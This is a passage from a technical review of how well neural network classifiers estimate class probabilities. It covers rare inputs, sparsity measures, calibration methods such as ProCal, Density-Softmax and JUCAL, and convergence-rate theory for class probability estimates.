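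The comparison also depends on the assumption that the decoder produces a different image for every point on the plane. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each digit at a point, but the classifier receives only the image. The probability given the image is the same if the image identifies the point. Pan and colleagues support this assumption by arguing that the MNIST images lie on a two-dimensional surface and that the decoder is continuous, but a continuous function can produce the same image from different points.

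If two equally common points produce the same image, and the probability of a 4 is 0.9 at one and 0.3 at the other, the correct output for the image is 0.6. In the comparison, even a perfect classifier would then appear to have an error of 0.3 at both points. Nearly identical images would cause a similar problem in practice. Searching for distant points whose decoded images are almost the same would test the assumption.

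The decoder could also create a false link between density and error. It learned from the t-SNE positions of real digits, so it had few examples in the gaps between digits and at the edges of the plane. The Gaussians have low density in mostly the same places. If the decoder produces ambiguous or repeated images there, the measured error will be high in low-density regions even for a classifier that handles rare inputs well.

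Pan and colleagues call this case "pseudo high dimensional". The description is fair because each image has hundreds of pixels, but the collection varies in only two ways, far fewer than real photographs do.

### What the two studies mean by sparsity

For the ten digits, Pan and colleagues replaced |2p − 1| with a measure called H_G. It takes the prior times the density of each class at a point v, and adds up the negative logarithms:

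H_G(v) = −Σ log[p(y=k) f(v|y=k)].

By Bayes' rule, each product in the brackets equals f(v) p(y=k|v). With ten classes, the measure therefore splits into

H_G(v) = −10 log f(v) − Σ log p(y=k|v).

The first term depends only on density. If the density halves while all ten class probabilities stay the same, H_G rises by 6.9. A finding that errors are larger where H_G is high therefore partly repeats the finding about density.

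At the same density, H_G is 18.5 higher at a point where one digit has a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01 than at a point where all ten digits are equally likely. Reducing the density to about a sixth raises H_G by the same amount, even if the digits remain equally likely.

The measure comes from signal processing, where a signal is sparse if a few of its components hold most of its energy. In *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, Hurley and Rickard (2008) tested fifteen such measures against six criteria, which they explain in terms of wealth. For example, taking money from the rich and giving it to the poor should lower the measure, and making everyone ten times richer should leave it unchanged. H_G meets only two of the six criteria. It meets the first of these examples but fails the second, which is why density affects it here.

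The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, is the only one of the fifteen measures that meets all six. In the example with ten digits, it is 0 when the digits are equally probable and 0.81 when one has a probability of 0.91, whatever the density. It would have been better for separating the two influences.

H_G would have another problem even without the density term. The logarithm gives great weight to classes that are almost impossible. Suppose an image is equally likely to be a 4 or a 9, and each of the other eight digits has a probability of one in a million. The second term of the formula is then about 112, compared with 42 for the image that is 91 percent certain to be one digit. The even split is therefore far more sparse by this measure, although neither of the two leading classes dominates.

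This matters for one example, in which Pan and colleagues follow a path across the plane from the digit 6 to the digit 1, passing through 5 and 8, with 16 images shown along it. The error peaks at images 5, 8 and 13, where they report low density and high sparsity. But these peaks lie roughly where one digit changes into the next. The probability of a 5 is rising around image 5, and an 8 is replacing the 5 around image 8. If sparsity meant the gap between the two leading classes, as in the one-dimensional study, it would be low at such points. In both studies, errors are large where "sparsity" is high, but along this path the agreement seems to come from the change of definition.

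Pan and colleagues noticed that density and sparsity were correlated along their paths and attributed this to the arrangement of the ten Gaussians. The formula gives a more direct explanation. The negative log density of a Gaussian grows with the squared distance from its centre, so H_G is, apart from a constant, half the sum of the squared distances to all ten centres, with each distance measured in units of that digit's spread. H_G therefore mostly measures how far a point lies from the digits as a whole.

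Such a sum is convex, so it cannot peak partway along a straight line. The reported peaks in sparsity are therefore possible only if the path bends near them or the plotted values come from something other than the printed formula.

### Sparsity and the size of the possible error

The two-class measure does not include the density, and Pan and colleagues say that their search over many settings removed the correlation between the two. The measure has a different weakness because |2p − 1| is calculated from p, the number the network is meant to estimate.

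With two classes and a sparsity of s, the largest possible absolute error for any network is (1 + s)/2. An output can be wrong by at most 0.5 when the true probability is 0.5, but by as much as 1 when it is 0 or 1. Errors above 0.5 therefore require some sparsity.

A plot can show error rising steadily with sparsity even when sparsity has no influence on the outputs. For example, a network that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for every input has an absolute error of exactly s/2. In the setting with unequal spreads, its error would be 0.48 at −7, where class 1 has a probability of 0.98, and 0.06 at −10, where the probability is 0.56.

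Sparsity is also high near the centres of well-separated classes, where the trained networks generally did well, so arithmetic alone does not explain the results. High sparsity makes large errors possible, but something else must lead the network to make them, perhaps a shortage of samples or log-odds that change direction. To show that sparsity also makes the network's task harder, a study would have to compare how far the outputs' log-odds differ from the true log-odds at inputs with the same density.

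Sparsity is also of limited use as a warning sign for a real classifier, because calculating it requires the true probability. Substituting the network's own output gives a wrong value where that output is inaccurate, which is where a warning is most needed. At −12, if a network gave class 1 a probability of 0.6, the calculated sparsity would be 0.2, when the actual value is almost 1.

### How the choice of average affects the error

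Pan and colleagues averaged errors over evenly spaced inputs, without weighting each input by how often it occurs. In the setting with unequal spreads, the interval from −35 to −10 makes up 36 percent of the tested range but contains 0.75 percent of the samples. If the network were wrong by 0.9 throughout this interval and perfect elsewhere, its average absolute error would be 0.32 over evenly spaced inputs and 0.007 over the inputs the generator produces.

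The larger average, taken over evenly spaced points, gives errors in low-density regions much more weight than an ordinary test set would. It matters to someone who expects unusual inputs, perhaps because the classifier will move to a different hospital. The smaller average describes performance on more data from the same source and is closer to the quantity that training minimises.

A smaller doubt concerns the printed formula for the KL divergence, which multiplies the logarithm of each ratio by the class prior instead of p(y|x). With equal priors, true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and outputs of 0.8 and 0.2, the printed formula gives −0.29, while the correct value is 0.037. A KL divergence can't be negative, so this may just be a misprint. If the researchers did calculate it this way, their KL results would favour cautious outputs over correct ones. The absolute differences do not depend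 on the formula, and they led to the same conclusions.

### Which conclusions hold up

The finding about density is the best supported. A network can make large errors in low-density regions even after training on 10,000 samples of a very simple problem, with one input number and two classes. We would expect this, since errors at rare inputs add little to the loss. The digit study also supports the finding, though the decoder weakens it as independent evidence.

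Low density makes such errors possible but not always likely. The two worked settings suggest that a network can estimate probabilities adequately with almost no data when the log-odds continue the pattern it learned elsewhere, but may make errors when they change direction. A direct test would compare two inputs with the same density and true probability, differing only in whether the log-odds reverse on the way there. Pan and colleagues' generator could produce such pairs, as −12 and 26 show.

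The finding that the prior has little effect is credible for priors between 0.1 and 0.9 and samples of this size. The evidence that inter-class sparsity is a separate cause of error is much weaker, because one of the two definitions of sparsity limits how large the error can be and the other includes the density.

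## Why estimates fail where inputs are rare

A classifier's probabilities can be inaccurate for rare inputs because the training data contains few or no similar examples. If there are only a few, the share with each label may be largely due to chance. If there are none, the classifier extrapolates from patterns elsewhere in the data, which may not hold for these inputs.

### Estimating a probability from nearby examples

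The simplest estimate of p(y|x) is the share of nearby training examples that have label y. When x is a single number and the n training inputs have density f, a window of width h around x contains about n × f(x) × h examples. If n is 10,000 and the window is 0.5 wide, it contains about 1,000 examples where the density is 0.2, but only about 10 where the density is 0.002. When the true probability is 0.3, the observed share is typically off by about 0.015 with 1,000 examples and by about 0.15 with 10.

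A wider window holds more examples, but it also takes in inputs whose probabilities differ from p(y|x). Suppose that the probability changes by at most L per unit of x and that the density is roughly constant across the window. The average probability in the window then differs from the one at its centre by at most Lh/4, and chance adds a variance of at most 1/(4nf(x)h). Together these give

mean squared error ≤ L²h²/16 + 1/(4nf(x)h).

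The best width balances the two terms, and the typical error is then at most about 0.55 × (L/(nf(x)))^(1/3). If L is 0.5, lowering the density from 0.2 to 0.002 increases the best width from 0.16 to 0.74 and the bound on the error from 0.034 to 0.16. Because the bound depends on n and f(x) only through their product, getting the same guarantee for an input that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as much data.

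With d input numbers, the same calculation gives an error bound proportional to (nf(x))^(−1/(d+2)). For ten input numbers, a hundred times as much data lowers the bound by only about a third. Photographs have thousands of input numbers, so a network can't estimate their class probabilities by local counting alone. It has to generalise from images that are similar in some learned respect, and its estimate is accurate only if images that are similar in that respect also have similar class probabilities.

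When an input has few neighbours in the training data, a network can also give unlikely outcomes a probability near zero. Suppose ten patients in the training data resemble a new one, and the true risk of illness for such patients is 5 percent. There is a 60 percent chance that none of the ten is ill, and a network that reproduces their labels will then give the new patient a risk close to zero. With 1,000 such patients, about 50 would be ill, and a network that gave them all a risk near zero would have a much higher training loss.

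A lack of nearby examples can't explain every error in a low-density region. In the setting where Pan and colleagues found large errors, a window of width 0.5 at an input of −12 would hold about six examples. Nearly all would belong to class 2, the correct class there, so the error more likely comes from the model continuing a trend from other regions.

### What happens beyond the training data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) recount in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that such networks can become arbitrarily confident far from their training data. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

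1. Take an input and multiply all its numbers by a factor α, which grows without limit.
2. Each unit is linear on either side of zero, so the network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes its logits by a linear formula within each.
3. Once α is large enough, the scaled input stays in one region for good.
4. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless the two fastest-growing logits tie, the gap between the top class and every other class grows without limit.
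5. Softmax turns this growing gap into an output that approaches 1.

For example, if the log-odds are half of α, the output is 0.62 when α is 1, 0.92 when it is 5 and 0.993 when it is 10. The output rises this way even if there are no training examples near these inputs. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this, because dividing the logits by a constant only slows their growth.

High confidence far from the training data may still be right. Heiss and colleagues give the example of an electronic component tested between 10°C and 120°C that always failed above 100°C. Although 500°C is far outside that range, a confident prediction of failure is sensible there. However, our knowledge of electronics is what justifies that confidence. A ReLU network would be just as confident if the trend reversed outside the data.

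An input's direction from the training data matters as well as its distance. Heiss and colleagues compare an input that lies further along a clear trend in the training data with one that is equally far away at right angles to the trend. Some confidence is reasonable in the first case because trends often continue, but in the second there is no trend to extend.

### Why unfamiliar images often get less confident outputs

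Pearce and colleagues argue that the proof has little bearing on ordinary images, because pixel values have a fixed range and can't be multiplied indefinitely. They studied a different kind of unfamiliar input, such as a photograph of clothing given to a network trained on digits. To measure how well the softmax output separates familiar from unfamiliar images, they used the AUC, which here is the probability that a random familiar image gets a more confident output than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50 percent. In published tests, softmax outputs reach between 75 and 99 percent, and methods designed for the task typically add only 1 to 5 percentage points.

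They attribute this to two properties of trained networks. The first is that the later layers respond mainly to features that distinguish the training classes. An unfamiliar image tends to have fewer of these features, or unusual combinations of them, so the numbers in the last hidden layer are often smaller. Smaller numbers have the same effect on the softmax as a higher temperature. In a simple case with three classes, an image whose features point exactly towards one class gets an output of 0.995 if the feature vector has length 4, 0.91 if it has length 2 and 0.69 if it has length 1. (The classes' weight vectors have length 1 here and point in evenly spaced directions.)

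The other property is even spacing. Training tends to spread the classes' weight vectors evenly, which leaves more room for unfamiliar images to fall between classes. To test the effect of spacing, Pearce and colleagues fixed the final weights of a small network in several arrangements and trained the rest on images of three digits. Accuracy was at least 99.2 percent with every arrangement. The AUC for detecting images of clothing as unfamiliar was 98.9 percent with evenly spaced weights and 70 to 74 percent with three uneven arrangements.

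The outputs still failed to identify many unfamiliar images in harder tests. A ResNet-18 trained on each of five image collections, with the other four used as unfamiliar data, had an average AUC of 88.4 percent. Replacing the softmax score with an estimate of how common an image's features were in training raised the average to 92.6 percent. The researchers conclude that the remaining 7.4 points come mainly from unfamiliar images that produce the same features as familiar ones, but this assumes that their density estimate was accurate. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet scored 99.5 percent with the softmax alone, but they were tested on collections that are easier to tell apart, such as satellite images, pets and flowers, so the comparison doesn't show how much pre-training helped.

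The results of Pearce and colleagues are only a partial defence of softmax outputs because, as they point out, the results do not cover calibration. A digit classifier may give a shoe an output of 0.4 for "7", which is usefully low, but a shoe has no true probability of being a 7. A rare but legitimate input, such as a 7 written in an unusual way, does have a true probability, and the output can still be far from it.

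### Rare images in 504 networks

To find out whether outputs are less reliable for rare images, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, examined 504 publicly available ImageNet models. They measured how isolated an image is by its average distance to its ten nearest neighbours in the validation set:

proximity = exp(−average distance to the ten nearest neighbours).

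The distance is calculated from the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer rather than the pixels. Proximity is close to 1 when the neighbours are very near and approaches 0 for an isolated image.

For each network, Xiong and colleagues divided the images into five equal groups by proximity and compared the highest group with the lowest. They matched images from the two groups with nearly the same top output, drawing 10,000 from each group in turn and discarding pairs whose outputs differed by more than 0.05. If an output of 0.8 corresponded to the same accuracy at every proximity, the matched groups would be equally accurate. Their accuracies differed significantly for over 80 percent of the networks, and for 72 percent after a correction for the number of tests. In most networks, the isolated, low-proximity images had the lower accuracy.

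The evidence is broad, but the percentages are a poor measure of the effect's size, because with this many pairs a gap of about one percentage point is statistically significant. The validation set has 50,000 images, so each group has at most 10,000 and many images must appear in more than one pair. A test that treats the pairs as independent somewhat overstates the certainty of the results. The results from the 504 networks also aren't independent of each other, since all the networks classify the same kind of photograph.

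More accurate networks tended to have larger gaps, and transformers had larger gaps than convolutional networks. The good overall calibration of transformers is therefore weak evidence that they are well calibrated on rare inputs.

These findings are compatible with those of Pearce and colleagues. In the networks that Xiong and colleagues examined in detail, confidence fell as images became more isolated, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy.

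Xiong and colleagues also compared one unnamed network's accuracy on training and validation images. Among images with low proximity, training accuracy was 31.67 percentage points higher than validation accuracy, but the gap was only 0.6 points among those with high proximity. We would expect this if the network had memorised the labels of isolated images. An isolated image has few neighbours with other labels, so the network can fit its label without making errors elsewhere. However, isolated images may also be harder to classify. If their labels are partly random, memorising them would produce a large gap even in a region with plenty of data.

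Temperature scaling, which uses the same temperature for every input, did little to reduce the gap between isolated and typical images. A gap also remained in most networks after two other corrections, including a form of isotonic regression.

Proximity is an imperfect proxy for the input density f(x), because the network can stretch some parts of the input space and compress others when it maps inputs to features. A common but confusing photograph may fall between two classes in feature space and have few close neighbours. A rare one may have features like those of a common class and so have many close neighbours, as did many of the unfamiliar images in the tests by Pearce and colleagues. The proximity results therefore show that outputs are less reliable for images with unusual features, which probably include many rare images but also differ from them as a group.

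### Measuring and correcting the error by proximity

Ordinary calibration error can miss this problem completely. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, a network outputs 0.7 for every image, half of which have low proximity and half high. It correctly classifies 50 percent of the low-proximity images and 90 percent of the high-proximity ones. Its overall accuracy is therefore 70 percent, which matches its output, so the expected calibration error is 0.

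Their alternative, the proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE), compares output and accuracy separately for each level of proximity:

PIECE = average of |P(correct | output, proximity) − output|.

In the example, both groups have a gap of 0.2, so PIECE is 0.2. PIECE is never smaller than the ordinary calibration error, because combining groups can cancel gaps in opposite directions but can't create new ones. It also captures the part of the grouping loss that varies with proximity.

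Xiong and colleagues divide the images into 15 groups by output and each of these into 10 by proximity. With 25,000 test images, each of the 150 bins holds about 167. Even a perfectly calibrated network would show an average gap, by chance, of about 0.025 in bins with 80 percent accuracy and 0.013 in bins with 95 percent. A measured PIECE of around 0.02 on this test may therefore be entirely due to chance.

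ProCal, their correction, uses labelled images held out from training. One version groups these images by output and proximity and measures the accuracy in each group. It then moves each group's outputs only halfway towards that accuracy, because a full correction would be too sensitive to chance in small groups. In the example, the output of 0.7 would become 0.6 for isolated images and 0.8 for the others, which would halve PIECE.

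The other version avoids fixed groups. It estimates how often each combination of output and proximity occurs among correct predictions and among wrong ones, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a prediction is correct.

The table shows some of the results, with each pair of numbers giving the error before and after adding ProCal. ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings of the ImageNet classes, and the researchers fitted the corrections for it using only ordinary photographs.

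| Network and test images | Correction already applied | Calibration error | PIECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | none | 0.087 → 0.028 | 0.089 → 0.034 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | temperature scaling | 0.051 → 0.018 | 0.055 → 0.026 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | isotonic regression | 0.010 → 0.010 | 0.020 → 0.019 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet-Sketch | none | 0.039 → 0.020 | 0.063 → 0.029 |
| ViT-Large, ImageNet-Sketch | temperature scaling | 0.076 → 0.024 | 0.080 → 0.033 |
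| ViT-Large, ImageNet-Sketch | isotonic regression | 0.003 → 0.012 | 0.042 → 0.027 |

ProCal greatly improved the uncorrected and temperature-scaled outputs. On ordinary photographs, it barely improved outputs already corrected with isotonic regression, but the errors with and without ProCal were both close to what chance alone would produce.

In the last row, the calibration error on the drawings after isotonic regression was only 0.003, but PIECE was 0.042. With 50,000 drawings, chance would contribute at most about 0.022, so the outputs were too high at some levels of proximity and too low at others. ProCal reduced this hidden error but slightly increased the ordinary calibration error.

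ProCal improves the estimate itself by averaging over a narrower group of images instead of all images that have the same output. The result is still far from p(y|x), because the images in a group can have very different true probabilities. The correction also concerns only whether the top class is right, so a doctor can't use it to judge how likely the other diagnoses are. ProCal needs enough labelled examples with low proximity, and it can't learn a correction for a region without labelled examples.

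### Scaling the logits by density

*Density-Softmax*, a method from Bui and Liu (2024), builds the density into the network's outputs. Training has three stages:

1. Train the network with cross-entropy and a penalty that discourages its features from changing much faster or slower than the input.
2. Freeze the features and fit a separate model of how common each combination of features is. Rescale this density to lie between 0 and 1.
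3. Multiply the logits by the density and retrain the final layer.

For a new input, the network multiplies the logits by the density before applying softmax, which is equivalent to using a different temperature for each input. For the camera frame from the first section, a density of 0.1 would lower the top output from 0.80 to 0.38. Bui and Liu prove that the outputs become equal for all classes as the features move infinitely far from the training data, provided the estimated density falls to zero.

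They also show that equal outputs are the best choice in the worst case, when nothing limits what the true probabilities might be. Real problems usually do limit them. For a disease that affects one person in 1,000, an output of 0.5 for a patient with unusual test results is a poor estimate, and the class prior would usually be much better. For the component at 500°C, an output of 0.5 would be wrong by almost 0.5. Far from the data, Density-Softmax's outputs therefore indicate that the network lacks evidence, but they don't estimate p(y|x).

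The signal depends on the density model, and Bui and Liu warn that this model is not always easy to fit. If the model gives a high density to an unfamiliar input, the output stays confident.

### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the softmax outputs of several networks trained separately on the same task, usually from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the training data determine the answer, so averaging changes little there. They may extrapolate differently to other inputs. If four networks give "ill" probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.02, the ensemble gives 0.515.

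Because the logarithm is concave, the cross-entropy of an ensemble's averaged output can't exceed the average cross-entropy of the individual networks. The ensemble is therefore at least as close to the true probabilities, measured by KL divergence, as its members are on average, though it may still be worse than its best member.

Bui and Liu compared their method with a standard network and a deep ensemble. The table gives the cross-entropy for each, with the calibration error in brackets. The corrupted images have added blur, noise or similar distortions, and CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of photographs of the same ten classes.

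| Test images | Standard network | Deep ensemble | Density-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.159 (0.023) | 0.114 (0.010) | 0.137 (0.010) |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.40 (0.064) | 0.28 (0.025) | 0.26 (0.016) |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 1.05 (0.153) | 0.81 (0.087) | 0.68 (0.060) |
| ImageNet | 0.939 (0.032) | 0.857 (0.017) | 0.885 (0.019) |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 3.21 (0.103) | 2.82 (0.047) | 2.81 (0.042) |

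Cross-entropy is the better measure of whether the estimates themselves improved, because all three methods were tested on the same images and labels. The ensemble and Density-Softmax both had lower cross-entropy than the standard network on every test. The ensemble had the lowest on the original test images, while Density-Softmax was slightly lower than the ensemble on CIFAR-10.1 and clearly lower on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The two were nearly equal on corrupted ImageNet images.

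Density scaling accounts for only part of the improvement. Without the penalty on how fast the features change, accuracy on strongly blurred CIFAR-10 images fell from 91.2 to 78.6 percent, so much of the gain on distorted images may come from better features. Without density scaling, the calibration error on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.01 to 0.03. The results are averages over whole test sets, so they don't show how either method does on the rarest images.

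The ensemble is about four times as large as a single network and took about three times as long to process each CIFAR-10 image. Density-Softmax was almost as fast as the standard network but takes longer to train.

Disagreement between the networks in an ensemble is also a separate sign that an estimate is weak. A common measure of it is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. If two networks both give 0.5, this difference is 0. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, the average is still 0.5, but the difference is 0.64, close to the two-class maximum of 0.69.

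Networks in an ensemble can still agree on inputs far from the training data. ReLU networks tend to give outputs near 0 or 1 there, and several networks trained on the same examples may all extrapolate the same way. Their average is then as extreme as any single output. In a two-dimensional example from Bui and Liu, the ensemble's outputs gave no useful indication that points were far from the training data.

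### Adjusting confidence and disagreement separately

A temperature can make an ensemble more or less confident everywhere, but it can't make the output more cautious for rare inputs and more confident for common ones. JUCAL, the method of Heiss and colleagues, adds a second adjustable number that controls how much the networks disagree. For network m with logits fₘ and average logits f̄ across the ensemble, the adjusted logits are

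[f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁.

The number c₁ acts as a temperature. When c₂ is above 1, it moves each network's logits further from the average across networks. JUCAL applies softmax to each network's adjusted logits and averages the resulting probabilities. It sets c₁ and c₂ to the values that give the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

Suppose two networks give log-odds of 1 and 3 for an unusual patient. Their average output is 0.84. Setting c₂ to 3 triples the gap between the log-odds, which become −1 and 5, and lowers the average output to 0.63. For a common type of patient, the networks might give log-odds of 1.9 and 2.1. The same adjustment then lowers the average output only from 0.880 to 0.877.

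This can also stop confidence from growing far from the data. If the log-odds from the two networks grow by 0.5 and 1.5 per unit of distance, the ensemble's output approaches 1. With c₂ at 3, the rates become −0.5 and 2.5, so the networks' outputs approach 0 and 1, and their average approaches 0.5. Changing the temperature could not produce this result.

Heiss and colleagues tested JUCAL on ensembles of language models that classify texts, using six tasks, each with the full training data and with a tenth of it. JUCAL reduced cross-entropy by up to 15 percent compared with earlier calibration methods. On most of the 12 datasets, an ensemble of five models with JUCAL did better than an ensemble of 50 with temperature scaling. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

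The lower cross-entropy means that JUCAL moved the outputs closer to the true probabilities on average. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is also a plausible signal of weak evidence. In the larger ensembles, this estimate was lower with the full training data than with a tenth of it on all six tasks, while estimated aleatoric uncertainty did not consistently decrease.

The evidence for rare inputs is weaker. The text results are averages over ordinary test sets, and the clearest demonstrations of lower confidence far from the data come from artificial examples whose inputs are only one or two numbers. The validation data used to choose c₂ also contain few rare inputs, so the value that works best for common inputs may enlarge disagreement too much or too little for rare ones. If all the networks make the same mistake, there is no disagreement for JUCAL to enlarge.

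## How class overlap and the making of labels affect the estimates

More examples near an input make its class probabilities easier to estimate, but the difficulty also depends on whether a probability is, say, 0.001 or 0.5, even with equally plentiful data. If the labels come from a majority vote, the network learns the probabilities of the vote's outcome, which are usually closer to 0 or 1 than those of a single person's answer.

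### Small probabilities when classes barely overlap

For most photographs of everyday objects, one class is almost certain and the others have probabilities close to zero. For such data, Bos and Schmidt-Hieber (2021), in *Convergence rates of deep ReLU networks for multiclass classification*, worked out how fast a network's outputs approach p(y|x) as the number of training examples n grows. They measured the error by the KL divergence averaged over inputs.

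The KL divergence is infinite if the network assigns probability 0 to a class that can occur, so its average over training sets can be infinite even in a simple problem. In one example, every label is a fair coin toss, and the model can output 0 across one third of the input range and 1 across another third. With one input variable and ten training examples, there is a chance of about 1 in 59,000 that every example falls in those two thirds with a label that matches the output. The model then fits the data perfectly, but its KL divergence is infinite. Because this can happen with nonzero probability, the expected KL divergence is infinite too.

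Bos and Schmidt-Hieber therefore cap each logarithm at a number B:

truncated KL = Σ p(y|x) × min(B, log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)]).

Suppose a disease has a true probability of 0.05 and the network outputs 0. With the cap B set to 2, the truncated KL divergence is 0.051 instead of infinity. An output of 0.007 gives about the same value, so a guarantee with a low cap doesn't ensure that the estimate of a small probability has the right order of magnitude. A higher cap is stricter, but the bound on the error grows in proportion to B. If the network's outputs cannot fall below a small floor, nearly the same bound holds for the ordinary KL divergence.

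The speed of convergence depends on how often the true probabilities are close to zero. The condition, called the small value bound, is that for every class and every t between 0 and 1,

share of inputs at which the class has probability t or less ≤ C × t^α.

A larger α means fewer probabilities near zero. Every problem satisfies the condition with α = 0. If a class is impossible for some share of the inputs, no larger α will do. For α between 0 and 1, and leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of classes, the truncated KL divergence shrinks at least as fast as

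n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)),

where d is the number of input numbers and β measures how smoothly p(y|x) changes with x. With d = 4 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/3 when α = 0 and −1/2 when α = 1. Cutting the bound to a tenth then takes 1,000 times as much data in the first case and 100 times in the other. Values of α above 1 bring no further gain.

The theorem covers sparse ReLU networks (most weights are zero) whose size grows with n at a prescribed rate. It also requires the training loss to be close to the lowest such a network can reach, which ordinary training does not ensure.

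The bound also limits the difference between the square roots of p and q, so as the true probability gets smaller, the possible absolute error shrinks but the possible relative error grows. If the square roots differ by at most 0.05, an output for a true probability of 0.5 lies between 0.43 and 0.57. For a true probability of 0.01, it lies between 0.0025 and 0.0225. For 0.001, it lies between 0 and 0.0067, so the output can be zero or more than six times the true probability.

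### Why the class can be easy and its probability hard

Results about choosing the right class suggest the opposite. They usually rely on Tsybakov's noise condition, which for two classes limits the share of inputs with |2p − 1| ≤ t to C × t^a. The quantity |2p − 1| is the inter-class sparsity of Pan and colleagues, so a large exponent a means that one class or the other dominates at nearly every input.

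In *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification*, Kim, Ohn and Kim (2019) proved that networks trained with the hinge loss find the best class faster as *a* increases. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − *yf*), where *f* is the network's score and *y* is the label, 1 or −1. Its expected value is lowest when *f* equals the more likely label at every input. The output of a network that reaches this minimum therefore shows only whether the true probability of class 1 is above or below 0.5.

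Expected cross-entropy is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal p(y|x). In *Classification with Deep Neural Networks and Logistic Loss*, Zhang, Shi and Zhou (2023) proved that for two classes and smooth p(y|x), the average KL divergence of a suitable network shrinks like n^(−β/(β+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. They also proved that no method can achieve a faster rate on the hardest such problems. Bos and Schmidt-Hieber found the same rate for α = 0.

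For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the input dimension d is 3,072 and the convergence rate is too slow to be useful. Zhang and colleagues showed that a much smaller number can replace d in the rate if p(y|x) is built up in steps that each depend on only a few values, as when small patches of an image combine into larger ones. This result applies to real class probabilities only if we assume they have this structure.

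*Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Zhang, Shi and Zhou, 2025), a later paper, compared the two goals directly. The table applies these results to d = 4 and β = 2, and shows how many times larger the dataset must be to make the guaranteed error ten times smaller, ignoring logarithmic factors. The excess error rate is a classifier's error rate minus the Bayes error.

| True probabilities | Excess error rate | KL divergence |
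|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with no other restriction | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Rarely near 0.5 (a = 1) | about 320 | 1,000 |
| Never within a fixed distance of 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Always exactly 0 or 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Rarely near 0 or 1 (α = 1) | 10,000 | 100 |

(The two columns measure different things, so only comparisons down a column are meaningful.)

When the class probabilities stay away from 0.5, the more likely class is much easier to identify, but the KL divergence generally stays the same. In the problems used to show this, p is smooth and stays close to 0 or close to 1, so the same class is the best guess for every input. Very little data is enough to identify that class, but estimating its probability is as hard as it would be without the restriction.

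Zhang and colleagues explain the difference by what each loss makes the network learn. The best class changes abruptly at p = 0.5 and is constant on either side, so keeping p away from 0.5 removes the only difficulty. The log-odds change smoothly at 0.5 but diverge as p approaches 0 or 1, and Tsybakov's condition generally does not prevent this. The exception is when every probability is exactly 0 or 1, because there are then no small probabilities to tell apart. The researchers cite their own forthcoming work for the faster rate in this case.

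Suppose a screening program estimates patients' risk of a disease at 1 in 10,000 when their true risk is 1 in 1,000. If the program only has to choose between "ill" and "healthy", it still chooses the more likely label, and its error adds only 0.0014 to the average cross-entropy. But a hospital that used the outputs to predict how many cases it would miss would underestimate the number by a factor of ten.

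Kim and colleagues found a fast rate for cross-entropy, but it applies to choosing the class rather than estimating probabilities. Their theorem caps the magnitude of the network's log-odds and assumes that the true log-odds exceed this cap in magnitude at almost every input. The network's probabilities are therefore less extreme than the true ones almost everywhere, although it still finds the right class.

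The paper's evidence that real images meet this assumption is a histogram of a network's outputs for cats and dogs from CIFAR-10, most of which are very close to 0 or 1. An over-confident network would produce the same histogram. In the paper's accuracy tests, networks trained on 5,000 images of each class were wrong about 12 percent of the time with either loss. If the network behind the histogram did no better, many of its near-certain outputs were wrong.

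### Overlapping classes and memorised labels

When classes overlap, a network that memorises its training labels gives outputs near 0 or 1 where intermediate ones would be correct. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, asked whether temperature scaling can repair such a network afterwards. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

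1. There are many classes, all roughly equally common, and far more training examples than classes.
2. A fixed fraction of the classes each share at least a proportion v of their inputs with one or more other classes, but never with more than a fixed number of them.
3. Within the shared regions, the density of each class is roughly even.
4. The network fits every training label. With k classes, the logit for the label exceeds every other logit by more than log k, while the other logits stay close to one another.
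5. In the shared regions, the logit for a training example's label hardly changes in a small neighbourhood around many of the examples.

The fourth assumption is realistic for networks trained to the end. For ten classes, it requires a gap of 2.3 between the largest logit and the runner-up. Chidambaram and Ge trained a ResNeXt-50, an image network, on CIFAR-10, and on the training images its largest logit averaged 14.6 and the runner-up 0.4.

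Under these assumptions, the average KL divergence after temperature scaling is at least proportional to (v − 1/k) × log k. This holds even if someone who knows the true probabilities picks the temperature.

For example, suppose there are 100 classes, and an input that is equally likely to be A or B lies right next to a training example labelled A. The network gives A a high logit and the other 99 classes a logit of 0 each. Temperature scaling then can't raise B's probability without raising those of the 98 impossible classes by the same amount. The best temperature for this input gives 0.5 to A and about 0.005 to B, for a KL divergence of ½ log 99, or 2.30. Giving every class 0.01 would result in a divergence of 3.91.

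Chidambaram and Ge call the scaled network no better than random in the sense that both numbers grow in proportion to log k, though the network does noticeably better than random in this example.

With two classes, this obstacle disappears, because a high temperature can bring both outputs to 0.5. But a temperature that gives accurate probabilities for inputs where the classes overlap is too high for other inputs.

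### Training on blends of examples

Mixup instead changes the training by blending pairs of examples and their labels in the same proportion. An image blended from 70 percent cat and 30 percent dog gets a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". A network that fits these targets has to give both classes some probability between two examples with different labels, rather than keeping one output near 1 all the way across.

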